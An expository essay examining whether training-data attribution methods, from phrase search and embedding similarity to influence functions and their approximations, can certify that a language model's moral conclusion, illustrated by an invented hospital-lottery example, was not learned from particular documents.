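# Can training-data attribution show that a model's moral conclusion was not learned from its data?

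## Why anyone would want to show that a moral conclusion was not learned

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to something the model writes. Researchers mostly use them to find sources, such as the mislabelled example behind a wrong prediction or the web page behind a false claim. In principle, they could also suggest that a model did not get an answer from a particular set of documents, if every document in the set scores close to zero for that answer. Such a negative result would be useful for moral answers.

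### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are usually billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a process that adjusts these strengths when the model makes mistakes.

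The loss is the measure of a mistake. Suppose a training document contains the words "the losers deserve an apology", and the model, having read as far as "an", gives "apology" a probability of 0.02. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, about 3.9. Had the model given "apology" a probability of 0.2, the loss would have been about 1.6. The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up by a tiny amount. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of text. If z₁ to zₙ are the training documents, θ stands for all the parameters together and L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, then training looks for a θ that makes the average loss small:

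$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

This procedure does not record what each document contributes. Each document slightly changes billions of numbers, and its changes are mixed with those from all the other documents, so anyone who wants to know a document's contribution has to estimate it.

Training happens in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for a family of models whose training data are entirely public. The first stage, pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of general text, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A further 100 billion tokens strengthened mathematics, code and question answering, and another 50 or 100 billion taught the model to handle long documents. The model was then fine-tuned on example answers. Preference tuning followed, using pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The last stage was reinforcement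 learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This stage may use only a prompt and a reward, with no target text.

### The value of a second witness

Most moral questions have no answer key. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog considers this the biggest obstacle to getting good philosophy out of AI, and the essay's remedies rely on agreement. In one, philosophers grade models on the quality of their reasoning, the resulting models grade the next generation, and so on. In another, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers build several systems with different rules of reasoning, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and put the uncheckable questions to the best performers. If very different systems converge, Bentham's Bulldog would take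 that as evidence that they are tracking the truth.

Agreement carries that weight only if the parties did not copy from a common source. Ten newspapers that reprint one agency report still amount to one report. The same point holds for a model. Let H be what people have already written about a moral question, T the proposition that a certain view is true, and M the event that the model endorses the view. If the model merely repeats H, then

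$$P(M \mid H, T) = P(M \mid H, \text{not } T)$$

The model would have endorsed the view either way, so a reader who already knows H has no reason to become more confident on learning M. (A reader who does not know H learns only about human opinion.) For the same reason, when several models have trained on much the same web pages, one model's agreement with another is no reason for more confidence. Bentham's Bulldog finds some reassurance in the human training data, because a system that cannot feel pain may still pick up the human intuition that pain is bad. That is a fair answer to the worry that AI lacks some faculty needed for moral thinking, but the model's endorsement of an intuition it picked up this way is not independent evidence for that intuition.

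People who test models for moral ability have a related worry. Haas, Bridgers and Manzin, writing in *Nature* in 2026 with several co-authors, describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. One of those co-authors, the philosopher Joshua May, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, models have in effect memorised the published test questions and the experts' commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that no model has seen, but someone would then have to establish that each question and its answer were absent from several trillion tokens of training data.

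Readers can judge any part of a model's argument that can be checked step by step, as a mathematical proof can, without knowing where it came from. But moral arguments usually rest on premises that a reader either finds compelling or doesn't. To assess those premises, the reader falls back on other evidence, so it is useful to know where the conclusion came from. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) makes a similar observation about reading in general: knowing who wrote a text helps readers decide how far to trust its details and when to look for independent sources.

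Asking a model to explain a moral choice is a poor way to find out which documents influenced it, because the explanation may not fit the choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, a 2026 analysis of moral explanations from 13 language models, found that their justifications clustered in the two highest stages of a scale of moral development, and that some models gave these justifications for choices typical of much lower stages.

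Someone might want proof that a model's surprising moral conclusion came from somewhere other than human writing on the subject, because others could give the model's agreement no weight if it might just be repeating what it read. The proof would only remove that objection. It would not establish whether the conclusion is true, since a conclusion that no document taught could still be a mistake or a quirk of the training method, and one taken from a textbook could be true.

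### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has 40 doses of a scarce medicine and 100 patients who need it equally, so the staff hold a fair lottery. Someone asks a language model what, if anything, the hospital owes the 60 patients who lost. The model concludes that those who run a fair lottery for a scarce medicine owe the losers an apology.

The conclusion is a little odd, because people generally apologise for wrongs and a fair lottery is meant to wrong nobody. But it is not absurd, and a philosopher might well want to know whether the model reached it independently or was repeating someone.

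Several bodies of text could lie behind a model's conclusion that the losers of a medical lottery are owed an apology, and none of them needs to mention such an apology. Philosophers have written about moral residue, the guilt or obligation that may remain after a person has chosen the best option open to them in a conflict of duties. Doctors, ethicists and officials have long debated how to ration organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds, including by lottery. Everyday norms of apology appear in advice columns, novels, customer-service scripts and countless forum posts in which people say sorry for things that were not their fault. An essay on moral residue might supply the idea that a justified act can leave an obligation, the rationing debate might supply the lottery, and the advice columns might supply the apology as the usual way to meet that obligation.

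Or some forgotten blog comment may contain exactly the answer the model gave. Or perhaps no document had much influence. If human raters preferred considerate answers during reinforcement learning, the rewards may have pushed the model towards apologising in general.

### Three ways of tracing an answer

Suppose an auditor has the complete training corpus, which most developers keep private, and sets out to trace the apology sentence.

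The simplest approach is to search the training data for the words in the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for an earlier generation of the Olmo models, across 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so searching for a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each position in the model's answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the corpus. It keeps the runs made of the rarest words, fetches up to ten passages for each, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole exchange. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

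In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this tool to trace 26,382 English answers that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model gave to moral test questions. Only about 3.1% of the tokens belonged to passages that matched the training data. The matches were mostly in the intermediate reasoning, not the verdict, and the overlap was nearly the same for right and wrong verdicts. Farid and colleagues take this as a sign that the model abstracts over many sources instead of reproducing any of them. The result is evidence against wholesale recitation, but much weaker evidence against borrowing, because a model that paraphrased a single essay from beginning to end would also produce a low percentage.

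Computer code shows most clearly how easily rewording hides a source, because the true origin is known. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on snippets with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a standard measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name cuts a long match into short pieces that many unrelated documents share. Rewording a moral argument, for example by writing "drawing lots" for "lottery" and "should say sorry" for "owe an apology", breaks up matches in the same way.

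An auditor can get round this by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest document d in the corpus C, where φ is the embedding:

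$$\min_{d \in C}\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

The researchers cut the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens, retrieve the 100 chunks nearest to the model's text, and compare those with the text in more detail. They then divide the similarity by the typical similarity for human writing that was not in the corpus, so a score of 1 means that the model's text is about as close to the training data as new human writing is. In two small open models, they found reuse over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested. They point out that nonsense scores as highly novel, and they do not claim that a "novel" output has no relationship to the training data.

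The main limitation of these comparisons is that they leave out the model, so better embeddings would not fix it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support an output from training sources that influenced the model to produce it. Their formula for an exact match gives a document a 1 if the words of the output occur in it and a 0 otherwise, with no term for the model. Suppose two models write the apology sentence, but only one of them was trained on a certain essay about medical lotteries. The essay gets the same matching score for both, and the same similarity score under any outside embedding, although it cannot have taught the other model anything. Developers of tracing tools are similarly cautious about their own results. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved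 documents as causes of the output, and *DataDignity* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding source documents, describes a high rank as evidence of support and not as a definitive causal claim.

To find out what a document caused, the auditor has to ask what would have happened without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the direct method, which is to delete one training example, retrain the model on everything else, and compare the two models. In the lottery case, the auditor might compare the probabilities the two models give to the apology sentence. The difference is the document's leave-one-out effect, and it does depend on the model, because it measures how this training procedure responds to this corpus.

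Measuring the effect of every document would also be too expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model cost about $2.75 million, and it took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Repeating that for each of a million documents would cost about $2.75 trillion, and training corpora contain billions of documents. Researchers therefore estimate the effect, using either influence functions, which rely on gradients and require no retraining, or datamodels, which are fitted to a limited number of retrained models to predict a model's output.

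Comparisons that take less compute are poor substitutes for gradient methods because they generally don't pick out the same documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) ran 12 scoring methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, outside embeddings or word overlap. Agreement between these families was low and varied with the task. The study compares the methods only with one another, so it doesn't show which family is right. But its results mean that an auditor who finds no similar text has learned little about what a gradient method would report.

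Only the estimate of what would change without a document addresses causation, so "training-data attribution" here means that kind of estimate. A certificate is a statement, backed by evidence with a known error rate, that a conclusion was not learned from a stated set of documents. For the invented model, the set might be every text in the corpus on moral residue, medical rationing or apology. The auditor scores all of them against the apology sentence, and every score is low. Can these low scores together support a certificate?

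## Fixing what the certificate claims

Before scoring anything, the auditor in the lottery case has to decide what "not learned from these documents" means, which number will represent the conclusion, where to look, and how small an effect must be to count as zero. Different choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), a major lesson of recent attribution research is to keep the target separate from the method that estimates it.

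### Four readings of "not learned from"

Let D be the full corpus and S the documents under suspicion, here every text on moral residue, medical rationing or apology. The query, q, is the measurable quantity that stands for the conclusion. For now, let q(D) be the probability that a model trained on D, when asked about the 60 losing patients, concludes that the hospital owes them an apology. Let ε be the largest change that the auditor will treat as negligible. "Not learned from S" could then mean any of the following:

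- Single removal: every document d in S has a negligible leave-one-out effect, so |q(D) − q(D∖{d})| ≤ ε.
- Whole-set removal: taking out all of S at once and retraining barely changes the query, so |q(D) − q(D∖S)| ≤ ε.
- Distribution: training is partly random, so the auditor trains many models on D and many on D∖S, and the two sets of query values have almost the same distribution.
- Process: no document in S played any part in the training and answering that actually produced the sentence.

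Most attribution methods estimate single removal, so evidence for this reading is the easiest to find. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), a study of image generators, uses the term "certificate of non-attributability" for an image that stays the same when a source is removed, since the model could produce it without that source. Such cases can become common as training sets grow. In one experiment with handwritten digits, removing training images that looked very close to the output made no visible difference to it.

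But a model's conclusion may come from a document even if removing that document would not change the conclusion. Suppose the forgotten blog comment about lottery losers appears on both its original site and a mirror. With both copies in the corpus, the model has a 0.20 probability of concluding that an apology is owed. That probability stays at 0.20 if only one copy is removed, which makes this a case of overdetermination, but falls to 0.02 if both are removed. Every document passes the single-removal test even though the conclusion came from the comment, and the claim is false on the other three readings.

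Copyright researchers have run into the same problem. Under a standard called near access-freeness, a model's outputs must stay close to those of a model trained without the protected work. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, points out that this guarantees the model won't reproduce a work only if the work occurs just once in the training data.

Averages can also hide an effect. Suppose S is a single essay on moral residue. With the essay, every training run gives a probability of 0.20. Without it, half the runs give 0.02 and the other half 0.38. The average is still 0.20, so an auditor who compares averages will find no effect, even though removing the essay makes the conclusion depend on randomness in training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, built a small regression problem that illustrates this. Removing one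 training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain, and a different point had the largest effect on the average. They therefore define influence as the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without the data, which a researcher can measure by comparing their means or variances, or by computing a distance between them.

The process reading is the strictest, and taken literally it is false for almost every document in the corpus, since training on a document nearly always moves the parameters a little. Only documents that the developer kept out of training could satisfy it, and the finished parameters cannot prove that a document was kept out. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, for the related problem of proving that a model has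 forgotten someone's data. Each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch, and a different batch can have almost the same average, so someone could replace every batch containing a given document and still reach practically the same parameters. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can offer auditable evidence only about the procedure it ran. An auditor checking the process reading therefore needs trustworthy training records, which influence scores cannot replace.

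Whole-set removal, checked over many training runs, is the best target for someone who wants to use the model as a second witness. If models trained without any of the writing in S usually still conclude that the losers are owed an apology, their agreement does not depend on that writing, even if the original model read and used it. Single removal does not establish such independence, and the process reading is stricter than this purpose requires.

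### Turning the conclusion into a number

Influence functions need a query that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, which a yes-or-no verdict does not. As Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of how models learn grammar, a binary measure stays flat under small changes and then jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined.

The simplest smooth query is the log-probability of one wording, such as "Those who run a fair lottery for a scarce medicine owe the losers an apology." This number depends on everything in the sentence, including its medical vocabulary, so a news report about a vaccine lottery could raise it without mentioning apologies. Another auditor who wrote "should say sorry to the losers" instead of "owe the losers an apology" would get different scores.

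Averaging over paraphrases reduces the effect of wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives some idea of how much this can help when a test scores answers by their likelihood. With one wording for each answer option, a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy differed by 4.4 percentage points between English and Spanish on the same test. Adding paraphrases cut the gap to 1.9 points. For a 120-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 4.0 to 2.7 points. But paraphrases of the apology sentence would all still be about a lottery for medicine, so averaging does little to reduce the topic's influence.

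The margin, which is the log-probability of the claim minus that of its denial, handles the effect of topic better than the single-wording query does. If the two log-probabilities are −20.0 and −21.2, the margin is 1.2, which means the model assigns the claim about 3.3 times the probability of its denial. If removing the news reports lowers both log-probabilities by 0.8, the result of the single-wording query falls by 0.8 but the margin stays at 1.2. If removing an essay on moral residue lowers only the claim's log-probability, by 0.5, the margin falls to 0.7.

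Whether the contrast is necessary depends on the claim. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. For facts and two of the four grammatical patterns, scoring the correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking as scoring its contrast with an incorrect one. The contrast was essential for the other two patterns, including the choice between "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", which differ by one word. A moral claim and its denial can be just as close ("owe an apology", "owe no apology"), so leaving out the denial would be risky.

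The auditor also has to choose the denial. "Owe the losers nothing" and "owe the losers an explanation" are both alternatives to owing them an apology, and a document about good manners might favour the apology over the first but not the second. Using many pairs makes the result depend less on any one choice. Dai and colleagues averaged over 307 to 462 pairs for each grammatical pattern.

There is a further trap in the formula. Dai and colleagues do not use the margin m directly but a loss based on it, whose gradient is

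$$\nabla \ell = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla m$$

The fraction is 0.5 when the margin is 0, but about 0.0067 when the margin is 5. This suits their purpose of concentrating on preferences the model holds weakly. In an audit, though, every document would score about 75 times lower just because the model was confident.

Ordinary log-probability has a similar property. The gradient of a token's log-probability is 1 − p times the gradient of its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that this factor can spoil the ranking of training documents when it is present in those documents' gradients, because it gives less weight to the tokens the model has learned best, which may be the ones that state the fact. In one case, with a model fine-tuned on invented facts, switching to log-odds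 moved a true source from 582nd of 1,000 documents to first.

### Querying a concept

Margins still tie the query to particular sentences. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that a query based on the loss for one example tends to retrieve text that shares that example's incidental features. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary and deliberately harmful opinions and asked it about revenge. Its answer recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They then used a language model's internal features to group the training data by topic. The topics that standard influence functions ranked highest included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Similarly, in the lottery case, text about hospital administration could outrank text about apologies.

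Their alternative starts from a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute as it reads. The direction represents a concept, such as "evil". If a(x) is the list of activations for a text x at one layer, the new query is

$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

which measures how strongly the concept is present. The rest of the influence calculation stays the same. With this query, the top topics for the revenge answer included conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

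Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four fine-tuning datasets, each half sound and half bad, covering opinions, medical advice, computer code and arithmetic. They ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, retrained, and had another language model rate the result for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. The concept query beat the standard one on all four datasets and took almost the same time (1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 1,161). For sycophancy, however, a method that needs less compute, because it compares activations without gradients, did better on the opinions and medical datasets. On real assistant conversations, the concept query did slightly worse than the standard one when the researchers kept only a very small share of the data, though the difference was within the error bars.

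The two sets of scores used the same model and data and differed only in the query, yet their correlation was just 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. This is the most important result for a certificate, because a document that looks negligible under one query may look important under the other.

"Evil" is also a broad trait with plenty of contrasting examples to build a direction from. An auditor would need a direction for the view that lottery losers are owed an apology, and could easily end up with one for an apologetic tone instead. The concept query is therefore more useful for checking the margin than for replacing it.

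### Where the auditor looks

A search of part of the training data can support a claim only about that part. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) scored the influence of 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The answers to factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents, but the answers to simple mathematical problems almost never did. The researchers acknowledge that the decisive documents may be rare and that their sample may have missed them. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to many of the reasoning steps, and the documents with those answers did not score highly.

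That is a reasonable way to study how models reason in general. It would be a poor way to rule out sources of the apology. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens is about 0.04% of the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus. If 1,000 documents of average length in that corpus argued for the apology, a random sample of this size would miss all of them with probability

$$(1 - 0.00042)^{1000} \approx 0.65$$

Researchers can score every document in a smaller corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports doing so for 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, with an 8-billion-parameter model. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, the auditor could define a smaller S and score all of it. But someone would then have to find the documents that belong in S, and a word search will not find them reliably.

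A certificate based on pretraining data should be labelled as covering only pretraining, because later training stages need separate treatment. Ruis and colleagues, for example, left out the fine-tuning data. Attribution methods exist for pretraining and fine-tuning, but *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a critical gap for reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* analyses one difficulty, which is that the model's behaviour can change the data it learns from next. If an early reward for an apologetic answer makes the model apologise more often, later batches will contain more apologies to reward. Deleting that early answer from the log and retraining on the rest would therefore not recreate what would have happened without it.

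The person asking can also supply the idea. "What, if anything, does the hospital owe the 60 patients who lost?" already suggests that something may be owed. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests such information by checking whether the answer would change without it. The auditor can ask the question again in neutral terms, and should apply the same test to any web pages the model read while answering.

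The number of attempts matters too. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that near access-freeness offers protection for a single prompt written independently of the training data, but not for many prompts or for one prompt that contains the protected work's ideas. Someone who asked the lottery question 500 times and kept the oddest answer would have to disclose that.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the auditor has to decide whether the reasoning is part of the query. If r is the reasoning, c the conclusion and x the prompt, then

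$$\log p(r, c \mid x) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(c \mid x, r)$$

Suppose r includes the step "a justified act can still leave an obligation". An auditor who scores only the last term takes that step as given, so the essay that taught it to the model may get a low score. Ruis and colleagues included the reasoning in their queries. Finding which steps the answer depended on is a separate task, and *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares methods for it.

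### Finding a source and ruling sources out

An auditor looking for a source needs one good hit, and can then read that document and test what happens without it. *DataDignity*, which describes nine models trained on invented encyclopedia articles, therefore counts a search as successful if at least one valid source is among the ten highest-ranked documents. Its best method is useful for finding leads because it succeeded in 52.2% of cases on average, compared with 37.3% for the strongest standard retrieval method.

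The same success rate is far too low for ruling sources out. In 47.8% of cases a source existed and none appeared in the top ten. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that S does or does not contain a source for the apology, and finds none in the top ten. Even if the method never raised a false alarm, the probability that S contains a source would fall only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.478}{0.478 + 1} \approx 32\%$$

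Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, describe a similar mistake in audits of data deletion. Auditors often use a test that predicts whether a document was in a model's training data, and count the document as forgotten if the test doesn't detect it. Sun and colleagues show that the model has not necessarily forgotten a document that the test doesn't detect.

To rule sources out, the auditor needs an upper bound on the rate of misses, measured on cases where the true sources are known. The auditor also has to fix the threshold ε in advance, because anyone who sees the scores first can set it just above the highest one. The threshold should follow from the claim. If the model prefers its conclusion by a margin of 1.2, and removing all of S reduces that margin by 0.1, the preference remains, while a reduction of 1.2 would leave the model undecided. The limit for a single document has to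 be much lower because, if effects simply added up, 50,000 documents that each contributed 0.001 would together contribute 50.

Such a threshold also requires scores that estimate the size of an effect, and many published scores do not. A ranking is enough to find a source, so researchers often rescale the scores to stop documents with unusually large gradients from dominating. Dai and colleagues do this, as do Sindlinger and colleagues, whose rescaled score is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. An auditor cannot tell from a cosine of 0.01 how much the margin would change, and so cannot compare the score with ε.

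## Scoring documents with influence functions

An influence function estimates how much the query would change if one document were removed from the corpus, so the auditor can compare this estimate with ε. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s for much simpler models, and language models violate several of its assumptions.

### Deriving the formula

A document is either in the corpus or out of it, but calculus needs a quantity that changes gradually. The derivation therefore gives the document an adjustable weight. In ordinary training every document has weight 1/n. Suppose one document, z, gets an extra weight w, so that training minimises

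$$J(\theta) + w\,L(z,\theta)$$

where J(θ) is the average loss over the corpus. Let θ(w) be the parameters at the minimum. With w = 0 they are those of the finished model. With w = −1/n the document has no weight left, which is the same as removing it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(w)) + w\,\nabla L(z,\theta(w)) = 0$$

As w changes, θ(w) has to move to keep this equation true. Differentiating with respect to w, and then setting w to 0, gives the speed of that movement:

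$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw} + \nabla L(z,\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{dw} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. Removing the document means a change in w of −1/n, so the parameters move by about H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)/n. If q(θ) is the value of the query for a model with parameters θ, the query then changes by about

$$\Delta q \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla q(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

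Apart from 1/n, the formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document. Once the document is gone, nothing keeps that loss down, so the parameters drift in a direction that raises it.
- H⁻¹ turns this drift into a distance. Where the average loss curves steeply, the other documents hold the parameters in place. Where it is nearly flat, the parameters can move a long way.
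- ∇q(θ) picks out the part of the movement that affects the query.

A negative score means that removing the document would lower the query's value. An essay that supports the apology should have a negative score. Some papers use the opposite sign.

### The mean of five numbers

The smallest useful example has one parameter and five "documents", the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. The loss on a number x is (θ − x)², and the θ that minimises the average loss is the mean, 10. Let the query be θ itself, so ∇q = 1. For the number 30, the gradient of the loss is 2(10 − 30) = −40. The second derivative of the average loss is 2. The influence estimate for removing 30 is therefore

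$$\frac{1}{5}\times 1 \times \frac{1}{2}\times(-40) = -4$$

In fact the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 5, so the change is −5.

To see where the missing 1 went, give the number 30 an extra weight w as before. The minimum is then at

$$\theta(w) = \frac{10+30w}{1+w} = 10 + \frac{20w}{1+w}$$

The influence function replaces this curve with its tangent at w = 0, which is 10 + 20w. At w = −0.2 the tangent gives 6 and the curve gives 5. They differ because the formula keeps the loss's curvature at the value it had with all five numbers present. Removing 30 also removes a fifth of that curvature, so the result moves further from 10 than the formula predicts.

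For a mean, the true change from removing one number is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate. That factor is 1.25 for the five numbers here and 1.000001 for a million. The gap could still be as large as it is here for a language model trained on billions of documents, because the model also has billions of parameters, and perhaps only five documents constrain the ones that matter for an unusual moral view. The gap also grows when we remove several items at once. The scores for 8 and 30 are 0.4 and −4, which add up to −3.6, but removing both changes the mean by −6, from 10 to 4. In all these cases the formula underestimates the effect, so it could lead someone to rule out a source that mattered.

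### What the derivation assumes

The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- The loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that training would reach from any start. Neural networks have many different minima, and the one they approach depends on the starting parameters and the order of the data.
- Training reaches the minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, and language models often see each document only once.
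- The Hessian has an inverse. It has none if the loss is completely flat in some direction. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, treat such flatness as a basic property of neural networks, which makes the classical formula ill-defined for them.
- The change is small. One document in billions usually qualifies, but everything ever written on medical rationing may not.

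Convexity may matter less than the derivation suggests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions as a limiting case of methods that follow the training run step by step, and their argument doesn't require a convex loss. This gives the formula some meaning for neural networks, but it doesn't ensure that its estimates match the results of retraining, and for a long time they mostly didn't.

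### A different question

In 2020 Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence functions often failed to predict what happens when a neural network is retrained without an example, and called the estimates fragile. Two years later Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts. They started from true retraining and moved towards the influence estimate, changing one thing at a time:

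- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the finished parameters without the document.
- The proximity gap comes from a penalty for moving far from the finished parameters. Practical versions of the formula include one.
- The non-convergence gap arises because an unfinished model keeps improving when training continues, whether or not the document is there.
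- The linearisation error is the difference between the curve and its tangent, as in the example of the mean.
- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

They measured these parts by removing 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from the training data of each model. For logistic regression, which meets the assumptions, all five were small. For the neural networks the first three made up most of the mismatch, and in a two-layer language model the non-convergence gap was the largest. The formula was therefore a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. It is the solution of

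$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta_s)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

where θₛ stands for the finished parameters, even if training stopped early. The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on z. The third, whose strength λ the researcher chooses, keeps the parameters close to θₛ. The result is a finished model after a gentle push to do worse on one document while changing as little else as possible.

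In five networks trained to read handwritten digits, influence scores barely correlated with the effects of retraining from scratch (rank correlations of −0.08 to 0.12) but correlated much more strongly with the proximal Bregman response (0.52 to 0.99).

Bae and colleagues argue that this substitute is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and even has an advantage because it leaves out the effect of extra training, which is only a nuisance to someone studying one example. Both points are fair, but the push starts from a model that has already learned from z. Suppose that early in training, an essay on moral residue helped the model form the idea that a justified act can leave an obligation, and that thousands of later texts then built on it. Pushing the finished model to predict the essay slightly less well would hardly disturb the idea, so the essay would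 get a low score. The certificate, however, concerns a model that never read the essay, and that model might have turned out differently.

Later tests on language models were also discouraging at first. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their settings. They attributed this to errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and changes in parameters that need not produce matching changes in behaviour. Since then, methods that follow the training run have predicted the results of retraining much better, though they have drawbacks.

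### Damping and the inverse Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 32 billion parameters has about 10²¹ entries, so nobody can store or invert it. Researchers use several approximations instead, and each can lower the score of a true source.

Most researchers start by replacing H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which treats the model's outputs as linear in the parameters. G never has negative curvature, which H can have, but it can still be flat in some directions, so researchers add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature σ, the formula then multiplies by 1/(σ + λ) instead of 1/σ. If σ is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the multiplier drops from 1,000 to about 10.

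A hundredfold cut sounds like an obvious way to lose a source, especially as content that few documents share probably lies in directions of low curvature. But part of the cut is correct. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, worked out what the multiplier should be for a model that has taken K training steps with a learning rate (step size) of η:

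$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, this is also about 10 when σ is 0.001. In a direction this flat, the parameters can't travel far in 100 steps, so the document can't have moved them far either. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) gives roughly the same result. Choosing λ = 1 instead makes the score in that direction ten times too low. An auditor should therefore derive the damping from the length of training, or at least report how the scores change with λ.

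Damping ensures that the inverse exists, but calculating it still takes too much compute. An older technique, LiSSA, builds up the product of the inverse and a gradient by adding successive corrections, often thousands of them. Zhu and Cangelosi show that the error from stopping early is the sum of the omitted corrections. The omitted corrections matter most where the curvature is low, so stopping early acts like additional damping.

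### Curvature from two small matrices

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works in three stages:

1. It treats each layer of the network separately, as if changing one layer had no bearing on the curvature of another.
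2. Within a layer, the gradient for each connection is the product of a signal coming in and an error signal coming back. The method assumes that these two are statistically independent. The layer's curvature is then a Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, of one matrix for the incoming signals and one for the error signals.
3. This product supplies a set of directions. The method keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each of them afresh, because the values implied by the independence assumption can be wrong.

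For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has 10¹² entries. EK-FAC stores about three million numbers.

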